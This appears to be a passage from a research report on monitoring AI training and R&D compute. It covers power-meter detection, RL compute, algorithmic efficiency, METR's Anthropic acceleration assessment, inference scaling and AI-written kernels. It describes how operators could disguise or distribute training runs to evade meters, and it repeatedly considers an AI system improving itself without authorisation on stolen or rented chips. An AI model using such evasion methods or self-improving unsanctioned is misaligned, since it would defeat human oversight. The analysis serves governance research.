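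Generation uses chips inefficiently because the model produces one token at a time, and the chips have to read its weights from memory again for each one. An H100 takes about 20 milliseconds to read its entire memory, according to *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*. Servers recover some of the lost efficiency by generating many attempts in parallel, but the chips also have to read each attempt's stored context. During the update, the whole text of an attempt already exists, so the chips can process thousands of tokens each time they read the weights.

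Slow generation also sets a minimum duration for a training run, because extra chips allow more attempts in each round but don't finish a single attempt sooner. At 60 tokens a second, which the same post describes as practical for the largest models, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 28 minutes. If every round waits for its longest attempt, only about 4,700 rounds fit into 90 days. Developers can avoid part of the wait by loading new weights while long attempts are still under way, but the model then learns from attempts that an older version began.

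There is no good public figure for how much of a frontier model's training compute goes to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI says in a newsletter post on software progress that there is too little public data on post-training compute even to work out a trend. A comment in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* refers to reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining, which would make it half of the total, but this is an outsider's guess. If it is right, reinforcement learning takes more than half of the chip time, because at the utilisation rates above, 10²⁷ FLOP of it takes 1.1 billion H100-hours, compared with 700 million for the same amount of pretraining.

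These rounds are also much longer than the one-second cycle that a facility meter can pick up. On 10,000 chips that alternate between generation and updates, the example round would take about ten minutes, more than half of it spent on generation. Even the update may lack a one-second cycle. If the software adds up the changes from all 64,000 attempts before the copies exchange anything, they exchange only once per round, and Kimpson and colleagues searched only for cycles that repeat between 0.3 and 1.7 times per second. They say an inspector could search for slower cycles by analysing longer stretches of the recording, but they haven't tested this on reinforcement learning.

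Many developers use separate groups of chips to generate text and to update the model's weights. Even a probe on the generating chips would detect only inference. These chips could be in another building or country, because they only need to receive new weights and send back text. So a large part of this compute may be conspicuous in electricity use and on a cloud company's bill without being recognisable as training.

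### Disguising a run or spreading it out

An operator who knows about the meter can try to hide the regular cycle of pretraining. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways of doing so, and only one hid a large share of the five-minute recordings. This method varies the amount of work in each step so widely that the cycle disappears. The best version hid 73% of the recordings, but within a day the inspector still caught 87% of the runs that used it.

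The disguise also made learning less efficient. In a test on a model with 30 million parameters, training took 93% more compute to reach the same result. If that held at the frontier, 290,000 chips would need more than six months instead of 100 days, which would give every other monitoring method more chances to detect the run. But a test on such a small model is weak evidence about one with trillions of parameters. Kimpson and colleagues also mention a method that would not slow training. An energy store would discharge during each burst of calculation and recharge during each exchange, so the meter would record a flat load. An inspector could respond by putting a meter between the store and the chips.

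Spreading a training run over many sites makes it harder to monitor, because inspectors can't meter sites they don't know about. The obstacle is that each transfer between sites can take half an hour. Decentralised methods avoid a transfer after every step by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites exchange compressed updates, though this usually makes learning somewhat less efficient.

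The largest public run of this kind up to March 2026 was Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/2,000 of the compute of a frontier run. 140 H100s in one place could have done it in 100 days. Nobody has publicly shown that the method works at larger sizes, but the gap with frontier runs doesn't prove that it fails there, because the gap partly reflects how many chips the participants could bring together.

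A company or a state would have better connections than volunteers. If the fibre between its sites carried 100 terabits a second, it could send the 20-terabyte update in under two seconds. Epoch AI mentions training across more clusters as one way for developers to keep scaling up once training runs reach their maximum length.

If the 400-megawatt run were divided between forty sites, each would need 10 megawatts and about 7,000 chips. Epoch AI says that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find, and even its wider search misses many sites. Its *AI data centers* put its coverage at 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. A state hiding a run would also withhold the permits and announcements that help Epoch AI find sites. But the chips within each site would still work in step, so a meter there could detect them. The state would also have to obtain 290,000 chips, build forty sites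 and connect them, any of which might expose the run.

### The same capability with less compute

A frontier run needs so much compute partly because it uses this year's methods. With better algorithms and data, a later developer can reach the same capability with less. Researchers describe this as growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods. Epoch AI's best guess, given in a newsletter post, is that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The post describes the evidence as shoddy and one rebuttal of its author's earlier work as potentially devastating.

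Take the capability of a 10²⁷ FLOP run in late 2026, and suppose a monitor reliably finds hidden sites that draw 10 megawatts or more. A site just below that floor could run about 7,000 H100s and perform 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The required compute has to fall by a factor of 41 before the run fits. If it falls by a factor of g each year, the time until then is

years = log(10²⁷ ÷ floor) ÷ log(g)

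At the best guess of g = 10, this gives 1.6 years, or mid-2028. The answer varies a good deal with the floor and even more with the rate.

| Largest site that escapes notice | FLOP in 100 days | Twofold fall a year | Tenfold | Fiftyfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.0 years | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |
| 10 MW | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 5.4 years | 1.6 years | 1.0 year |
| 1 MW | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |

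Two things could shorten these times. A developer could run the hidden site for 300 days instead of 100, which would take about half a year off every entry in the tenfold column. Chips are also becoming more efficient. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at one site doubles every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven, so the power needed for a given amount of compute at the leading sites falls by about 30% a year. With the 10-megawatt floor, this efficiency gain reduces 1.6 years to 1.4, and 5.4 years to 3.5.

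The times may well be longer, though, because some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In experiments described in Epoch AI's post, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If much of the measured progress comes from such improvements, a developer confined to small runs gets less of it, and the table understates how well monitoring would work.

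Better data may matter more than better algorithms, and it probably helps small runs too. According to the post, capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which fits an explanation based on data better than one based on algorithms. One way to get better data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's capability with about 3% of the training compute. A hidden developer who can query a frontier model therefore doesn't have to repeat all the work that produced it.

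The yearly fall in the compute needed for training matters even for an AI system improving itself without authorisation. If that compute fell tenfold each year, a training run that would now take the system 80 years on a thousand H100s would take less than ten months after two years, provided the system had the new methods and enough data.

### How long each part stays conspicuous

The newest frontier pretraining runs are likely to remain conspicuous until at least 2028, both to an on-site inspector with a meter and to a cloud company that rents out the chips, because growth in the size of runs offsets gains from more efficient methods. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a frontier run in 2028, which would take about 2.9 million H100s 100 days even in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI expects the largest single site at the start of that year to have about 3.7 million H100-equivalents.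 A developer can hardly lead from small hidden sites unless someone discovers a method that needs far less compute.

Satellite images would show a data center built for large training runs but not the runs themselves, so they are more useful for checking a state's promise not to build such data centers than a promise not to carry out the runs.

The best guess is that the power needed to repeat a capability someone else has already reached falls below a 10-megawatt floor one to two years after the original run. A training limit with a fixed FLOP threshold would therefore allow increasingly capable models. Lowering the threshold would cover more developers. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP to February 2025 and projects more than 200 by 2030, so a monitor that lowers the threshold as a capability takes less compute will have many more runs to check.

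Monitoring is likely to weaken soonest for reinforcement learning. Probes on the chips that perform the weight updates should still be able to detect them, but an operator can move the text generation elsewhere and declare it as ordinary inference. To count it as part of the training run, an inspector would need to know where the generated text goes.

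## Experiments that test new training methods

Developers run experiments to find the methods that make training more efficient each year. The compute used for these experiments, rather than for final training runs or serving users, is called R&D compute. An AI system that speeds up this search helps improve its successor even if it plays no part in the successor's training run.

### From an idea to a training run

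Most ideas start as a change to a training method that already works, such as a different way of filtering text. A researcher trains two small models that differ only in that change and compares their errors. Researchers usually measure the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement without the change. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that frontier companies regularly find gains of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and once in a while about 10. If the gains multiply, four gains of 1.2 are worth slightly more than one gain of 2.

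A gain on a small model may vanish on a large one. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, describes many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale" (cited in Epoch AI's newsletter post on software progress). Researchers therefore repeat the comparison at several model sizes to check whether the gain holds up as compute grows. They test only a few changes near full scale, and those that still help go into the next frontier run. Anthropic has a dedicated team for this work, called Science of Scaling. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, based on a conversation with the team's leader, Ted Moskovitz, describes the aim as reducing uncertainty before the company uses the compute.

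The table below estimates the compute for one such search. The estimates use 720N² FLOP to train a model with N active parameters, as in the previous section, and 40% utilisation. The numbers of trials are invented for illustration.

| Trial | Active parameters | FLOP each | H100-hours each | Trials | Total H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 165 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 14 | 10,000 | 140,000 |
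| Medium | 12 billion | 10²³ | 69,000 | 100 | 6.9 million |
| Near frontier | 118 billion | 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | 5 | 35 million |

The whole search takes about 6% of the compute of a 10²⁷ FLOP run. The five near-frontier trials account for 83% of the search's compute and the 10,000 small ones for 0.3%. If a developer could skip the near-frontier trials, the search would need only a sixth of the compute. If it could skip the medium ones too, a few dozen chips could finish the search in half a year.

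### How much of a company's compute goes to experiments

In their accounts, companies usually group experiments and final training runs together under research and development spending. At the three companies that Denain and Wu compared, final runs made up only 10–23% of that spending.

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) provides the best update for 2026. It reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, mostly on research and development, with less than a third going to serving customers. If research and development took $5–6 billion, and final training runs took the same share of that as at the other three companies, about $4–5.4 billion would remain, or roughly half of Anthropic's total compute spending. At $2 per H100-hour, $4.5 billion would keep about 500,000 H100s busy for six months. This is an upper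 estimate for experiments, because the remainder also pays for work such as generating training data.

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

AI systems already direct some of this research. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of the company's R&D compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

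### Whether research can speed up on fixed chips

If AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers, a company could soon have far more research labour, but it would still have the same chips. People disagree about how much faster its methods would then improve.

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) sets out the case for scepticism before arguing against it. The sceptical argument is that machine learning researchers have to run experiments to learn what works, and experiments take compute. A very large AI workforce could use the chips more cleverly, but only up to a point. After that, progress would slow down, because each new idea is harder to find than the last and takes more experiments.

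Economists have a formula for this kind of situation, in which two inputs can partly substitute for each other:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is research labour, α is the weight given to compute and ρ describes how easily one input replaces the other. Suppose K, L and Y all equal 1 today, α is 0.5 and K stays fixed. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so Y cannot exceed 0.5^(1/ρ). If ρ is zero, the formula becomes Y = √(KL), and Y can grow without limit as labour grows.

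| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

Ten times the labour makes progress about two to three times as fast whatever the value of ρ, so the value matters mainly for much larger increases in labour. Economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. An earlier Epoch AI post used −0.4, a figure from American manufacturing, to argue that an acceleration driven by software alone would soon fade.

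Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0. The economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, and the argument depends on extrapolating them over several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight human AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if all their colleagues were as good as the best one.

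He also argues that compute is the wrong input to hold fixed, because researchers need experiments, and the same chips can run twice as many at a given level of capability when algorithms become twice as efficient. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of experiments the world could run at close to that size fell. Algorithmic progress didn't slow down, which counts against the objection that only experiments of that size matter and that better algorithms don't provide more of them.

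Some of his other replies are weaker. He finds a ceiling below ten implausible because unlimited superintelligent researchers could design better experiments and stop bad ones early. He may be right, but this is an intuition about the point in dispute, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. He also points out that developers need only one route that compute doesn't block, such as better data or scaffolds. That is a good reason to expect some progress on fixed chips, but not to expect it from methods that need large trials.

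### Methods that pay off only at scale

Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago studied successive versions of well-documented models and divided the improvements into two groups. Compute-independent improvements help both small and large models, while compute-dependent improvements help large models a lot but do little for small ones or even harm them. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text, looked unimportant in 2019 because researchers tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare. It later became a standard way to save memory in large models.

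The team then tested several improvements on a model with 165 million parameters, a scaled-down GPT-2. Three compute-independent improvements together gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5, while multi-query attention gave no gain in training. By comparison, Josephson puts the transformer's gain at 10 to 50 at large scale, and credits compute-dependent improvements with perhaps 99% of all gains so far.

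Epoch AI's post reaches a similar view by comparing transformers with the older LSTM design. Extended to 10²³ FLOP, the comparison gives the modern transformer a more than 20,000-fold advantage. Most of that advantage comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, and both changes bring larger gains as training runs grow. If past progress depended on a few such changes and on ever larger runs, forecasts that attribute all of it to research effort overstate what a larger AI workforce could achieve with fixed training compute.

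The evidence for this is thin, though. The 20,000-fold figure is extrapolated from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale in question. Nearly all the compute-dependent gains that Josephson found come from the transformer and its derivatives, so the 99% figure is largely about one invention. His tests also left out data quality, reinforcement learning and extra reasoning at inference, the sources of much recent progress. Epoch AI's post raises, but does not settle, the possibility that better practice tasks for reinforcement learning could be enough for a rapid feedback loop.

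Josephson responds to Davidson's point about the falling number of near-frontier experiments by arguing that companies now run "small" experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many effects that depend on scale. Three hundred H100s could perform 10²³ FLOP in about ten days, which matches the medium trial in the table above. If trials of that size are usually enough, a developer needs a lot of compute to find the best methods, but much less than a frontier run uses.

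The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 suggests that a fairly modest fleet of chips can be enough. Its final run took 2.8 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China, while Llama 3.1 405B took 31 million H100-hours. About 2,000 chips could have done DeepSeek's run in two months. Josephson notes that the methods behind this saving were mostly compute-dependent, yet a company short of chips made them work.

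### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and the use of AI.

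The public part of the case rests on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. METR settles on "around twice" for well-specified tasks and says it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

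METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which readers would need to settle the argument about compute. Without it, they have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had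 not expected much acceleration, so wishful thinking is a poor explanation for the result.

### How much of the speed-up came from chips

Ruling out training compute still leaves R&D compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips, since they now have more ideas to test. His calculation uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

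software progress = labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers k times as productive. If R&D compute stays the same, progress becomes k^0.55 times as fast, so k must be 3.5 to double the speed of progress. If the company also multiplies R&D compute by k, progress becomes k^0.55 × k^0.45 = k times as fast, so k only needs to be 2. On a logarithmic scale, labour then accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, attributing 44% to AI and 36% to R&D compute, with the remaining 20% due to other causes.

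The weak point is the assumption that compute grew in full proportion. Let s be the fraction of that growth, on the same scale, that really happened. Labour's share of the speed-up is then

0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.45s)

With s = 1, labour gets 55%. For labour to get 80%, s would have to be about 0.3, meaning Anthropic had made less than a third of the adjustment it should make under the model. Tadepalli thinks this unlikely for a company that watches its chips so closely, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post. Extra chips also become harder to get as a company takes more of them from training or customers. According to the same summary, AI's share would reach 80% only if the marginal cost of compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Anthropic's staff do seem short of chips. One told METR that the remaining bottlenecks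 were ideas and compute rather than code.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates how much faster researchers must be working if R&D compute did not contribute. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods. If methods supplied half of the old rate of progress and training compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total rate. If they supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. She gives labour and R&D compute equal weight, so progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, and researchers must be 4 to 9 times as fast. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she suggests the true figure today may be about 10.

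This means a tenfold increase in everything a researcher does. It is a very large claim, and an earlier estimate by another METR researcher, Kwa (2026), is much lower, at 2.5. Kwa worked from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, the same kind of formula gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or 2.8. AI-written code may be wordier, which would lower the figure to around 2. Kwa assumed that AI helped only with code, and some of his colleagues disagree with his estimate.

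Models improved between the spring and October, but a jump from 2.5 to 10 in a few months would be surprising. Tadepalli's account does not require such a jump. If R&D compute grew in step with labour, methods could improve two to three times as fast with researchers only two to three times as productive, which fits Kwa's estimate well. The 80% figure may therefore overstate AI's contribution. But if Anthropic bought or moved the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still the first cause.

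Steady growth in R&D compute would not explain an acceleration, because that growth was already needed to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. For compute to be the explanation, R&D compute must have started growing faster, either because Anthropic's total compute did or because the company moved chips into research. Anthropic's published totals don't show whether this happened.

### What a monitor would see

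Anthropic's R&D compute is very large, and the companies that rent it chips have records of the total, but it is hard to infer progress from that total. Total compute spending already grows about fourfold a year, so an extra doubling of R&D compute would make a company look six months ahead of its usual schedule. By Greenblatt's formula, that doubling would increase the rate of progress in methods only 1.4-fold. Speeding up researchers 3.5-fold would double that rate with no extra R&D compute beyond what the AI researchers run on.

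Larger individual trials are more conspicuous. Eight chips can finish a small one in under two hours. A medium one might take 1,000 H100s three days and draw 1.4 megawatts, about the size of the training jobs that Kimpson and colleagues treated as normal background in their simulated data centre. A near-frontier trial could occupy 29,000 H100s for ten days at about 40 megawatts. It should be recognisable as training from its power use, but at a company that runs many such trials, an inspector would learn nothing new from this. Power readings can't show whether the trial tested a gain of 1.02 or of 10.

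Better records of how developers use their chips would help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment.

A state bound by a limit on training could keep most of its research programme. A trial of 10²⁵ FLOP is a tenth of a 10²⁶ threshold, and a site the size of Horinger could complete one in under four days. The state could run dozens of these trials a year without breaking the limit, then train a much better model as soon as the limit lapsed or the state decided to cheat. New pretraining methods don't improve a model that already exists, so a monitor that misses the research still has a chance to notice the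 training run that applies it.

An AI system improving itself on a thousand stolen or rented H100s could run about 1,700 small trials a day or a medium one in three days, but a single near-frontier trial would take more than nine months. Its progress would therefore depend mostly on how large the trials needed to be. If Josephson is right about where the big gains come from, the system would find modest improvements and have to guess at the big ones, unless it could copy methods that a larger developer had already tested.

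## Longer reasoning, more copies and faster software

An AI system with too few chips to train a successor can still get more work out of the model it already has. It can let the model reason for longer on each problem, run more copies of it, or write serving software that produces more tokens per chip. None of these methods changes the model's weights, so a test for training would not detect them.

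Longer reasoning becomes a route to self-improvement when the system applies it to its own code, its training data or the software it runs on, but longer reasoning alone doesn't make lasting improvements to a model's capabilities.

### What more tokens buy

Each tenfold increase in the number of tokens a model processes usually improves performance by a similar amount, until the gains level off.

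The simplest method is to make many attempts and keep the best. If one team makes n attempts at a problem and another makes m, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the first team has it are n to m. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, express this in Elo points, the chess rating system, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Making ten times as many attempts is therefore worth 400 points.

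Four coding agents then worked on fourteen problems, including packing puzzles and speeding up chip code, using up to 100 million tokens a session. All four kept improving up to that limit. Several gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens at first, but by the largest budgets all of them had fallen below that rate, and starting a new session helped more than continuing the old one. On one packing puzzle, three parallel sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points. On a programming contest problem, the ten best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook the agents.

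A session of 100 million tokens on a model with 100 billion active parameters takes up to 56 H100-hours, the same as the agent search in the earlier example. The true figure is probably several times lower, because Liu and colleagues count an agent's history again each time the agent rereads it, while servers store and reuse most of that work. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports a reuse rate above 95% for its benchmark of agent work.

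The UK AI Security Institute tested a wider range of tasks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). Six models were given between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual allowance, on five benchmarks. Scores in research mathematics, command-line work and expert questions kept rising well past the usual budgets, but gains on other benchmarks were weaker. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small budget may understate a new model's ability by more than an old one's.

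In half of these runs, the model could submit up to 999 times and learned after each submission whether its answer was correct. Few real tasks offer such feedback. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, shows how much access to the correct answers can matter. Taking a majority vote over three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra raised the score by 0.5 points and used three times the tokens. Using the answer key to pick the best run raised the score by 4.5 points.

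Many self-improvement tasks have an automatic check, such as the speed of a program or the error of a small training run. Even on these tasks, extra tokens can stop helping. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) had agents train other models. On simple mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agents used extra tokens to refine their initial strategy and didn't find a better one.

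The point where gains stop varies a lot. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that two open models with 32 billion parameters did best on competition mathematics at about 12,000 tokens and got worse beyond that. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) made five models keep working after they would have stopped, and their accuracy levelled off or fell at a point that depended on the model and the type of task.

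### Whether inference can replace training

If longer reasoning can make up for less training, a limit on training compute is weaker than it looks. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, makes the best-known case for this in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). He distinguishes inference at deployment, when the model does its work, from inference during training, when a developer uses the output to train another model.

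On deployment, he cites estimates that ten times the inference compute improves performance as much as three to ten times the pretraining compute. An earlier version of his argument, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), turns this into a rule of thumb, counting in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of inference

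A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the inference would perform like a frontier model trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), while staying under every threshold in current law. However, chips that could run 10,000 ordinary copies would run only one copy with this much inference. Ord therefore expects people to use the method first for a few important tasks. He also says that current techniques often reach a plateau that no amount of extra compute can overcome.

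Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. But R1's developers had also trained it to reason, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of inference. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set, and that evaluators test models at that budget.

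Ruiloba Portilla (2026) replied in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), written in his own name. MIRI's governance team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and he uses public benchmark results to check whether longer reasoning would defeat such a ban. He finds diminishing returns to longer reasoning in every period he studied, and models with more training score higher with the same number of tokens. To score 70% on a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens in total, while models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300.

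He concludes that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference. (The two token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is closer to 1.2 orders.) Ord's rule gives almost the same rate, since 1 ÷ 0.7 is 1.43, but they disagree about how far a developer can extend this trade. At a rate of 1.4, making up the difference between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ in training compute takes about 16,000 times the inference, and Ruiloba Portilla expects a model to plateau before that point.

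He is probably right for a single line of reasoning on most tasks. But his data leave out repeated attempts followed by selection, which he names as a subject for further work. That method keeps producing gains when a computer can score the results. The number of tokens that models can put to good use has also grown. A training limit is therefore likely to restrict general capability more effectively than it restricts performance on tasks like writing faster code, where results are easy to check.

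Ruiloba Portilla finds Ord's argument about inference during training harder to dismiss. Its model is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. A network suggested promising moves, and a search that ran the network thousands of times found better ones. DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices, which made the next search stronger, and repeated the process. Within 36 hours the program was better than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days its Elo rating was 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it.

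Nobody had publicly shown this working for language models when Ord wrote, and he warns that it may stall quickly. Its inputs are getting cheaper, though. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks falls about 73-fold a year.

Most of the compute in such a loop would look like inference. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates a billion tokens of reasoning, and the developer trains it on the best tenth. Generation takes about 560 H100-hours and training about 42, so inference takes up 93% of the chip time. Ord adds that the EU's duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, so a company could improve an internal model this way without outsiders knowing.

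### Running more copies

At 10% utilisation, an H100 generates about 500 tokens a second from a model with 100 billion active parameters. If each copy works at 50 tokens a second, one chip can run ten copies, and a thousand chips can run 10,000. When a frontier training run ends, its 290,000 chips could run 2.9 million copies, which fits an estimate of "millions" by Anthropic's chief executive that Ord cites.

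Running ten thousand copies of a model gives less than ten thousand times the benefit of running one. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts helped most on questions a model can answer without tools, and least where an agent builds up its work step by step. Checking results can also become the bottleneck. *CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026) describes a system that ran more than a thousand agents at once to write faster chip code. The limit was how quickly the system could reliably measure their results, not the number of agents, and a single fix to the way it restarted raised the measurement rate 3.6-fold.

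Running more copies takes more chips and more power, so a large enough expansion is easy to see. Its purpose is harder to identify, especially now that agent work dominates commercial inference traffic, as Quilici and colleagues report. The copies would also be easier to spread across sites than a training run, because copies working on separate problems don't have to exchange updates every second.

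### AI-written software for AI chips

A chip training or running a language model spends much of its time on a few small programs called kernels, which carry out operations such as multiplying matrices. AI agents are well suited to making kernels faster because a computer can test within minutes whether a new version is correct and how fast it runs.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) is the standard early case. In this agent, Gemini models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next proposals. AlphaEvolve made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster. This shortened the training by 1%, which implies that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time. A 1% saving on a 10²⁷ FLOP run is still 7 million H100-hours. AlphaEvolve also sped up a version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, by up to 32.5%,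 and found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources without adding machines.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported larger gains at other companies. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the chemistry software company Schrödinger sped up both training and inference about fourfold for models that simulate molecules. At Meta, *KernelEvolve* (2025) reported speed-ups of 1.25 to 17 times from AI-written kernels across production uses. These gains may be so large partly because little work had gone into the code before.

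*How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the strongest case of a model improving the software it runs on. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels that OpenAI uses to serve its models, and its work on kernels cut serving costs by 20%. It also improved its own draft model, a small model that predicts several tokens ahead so that the main model can check them all in one pass. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model, then launched its training and stepped in when hardware failed. The improved draft model made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the same chips do about 1.44 times as much work. *OpenAI engineers claim to discover way to cut inference costs in half* (Hess, 2026) reports a bigger gain, but credits it to the engineers.

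Benchmark results vary widely. Dumoulin's system wrote kernels 4.4 times as fast as the reference code on 209 problems and ranked first on three public leaderboards. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took its problems from Alibaba's live services and measured each kernel against the fastest speed the hardware allows. The best of six plain coding agents reached only about 10% of that limit, and none matched the kernels Alibaba already used. In a smaller study, adding a library of expert knowledge and a search that could abandon dead ends raised one model from 28% to 42% of the limit, and its kernels beat the hand-tuned ones on both attention operations. A kernel at 42% of the limit can become at most 2.4 times faster, so rewriting kernels alone can't keep doubling speed. Methods like the draft model can go further because they change how much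 work each token takes.

The search for faster software needs little compute. *AutoKernel* (2026) describes an agent that edits a kernel, tests it and keeps the change if it helps, repeating this cycle 300 to 400 times in a night. It builds on a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent using a single chip ran 700 experiments on training code in two days and found 20 improvements.

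### A fixed fleet of 1,000 chips

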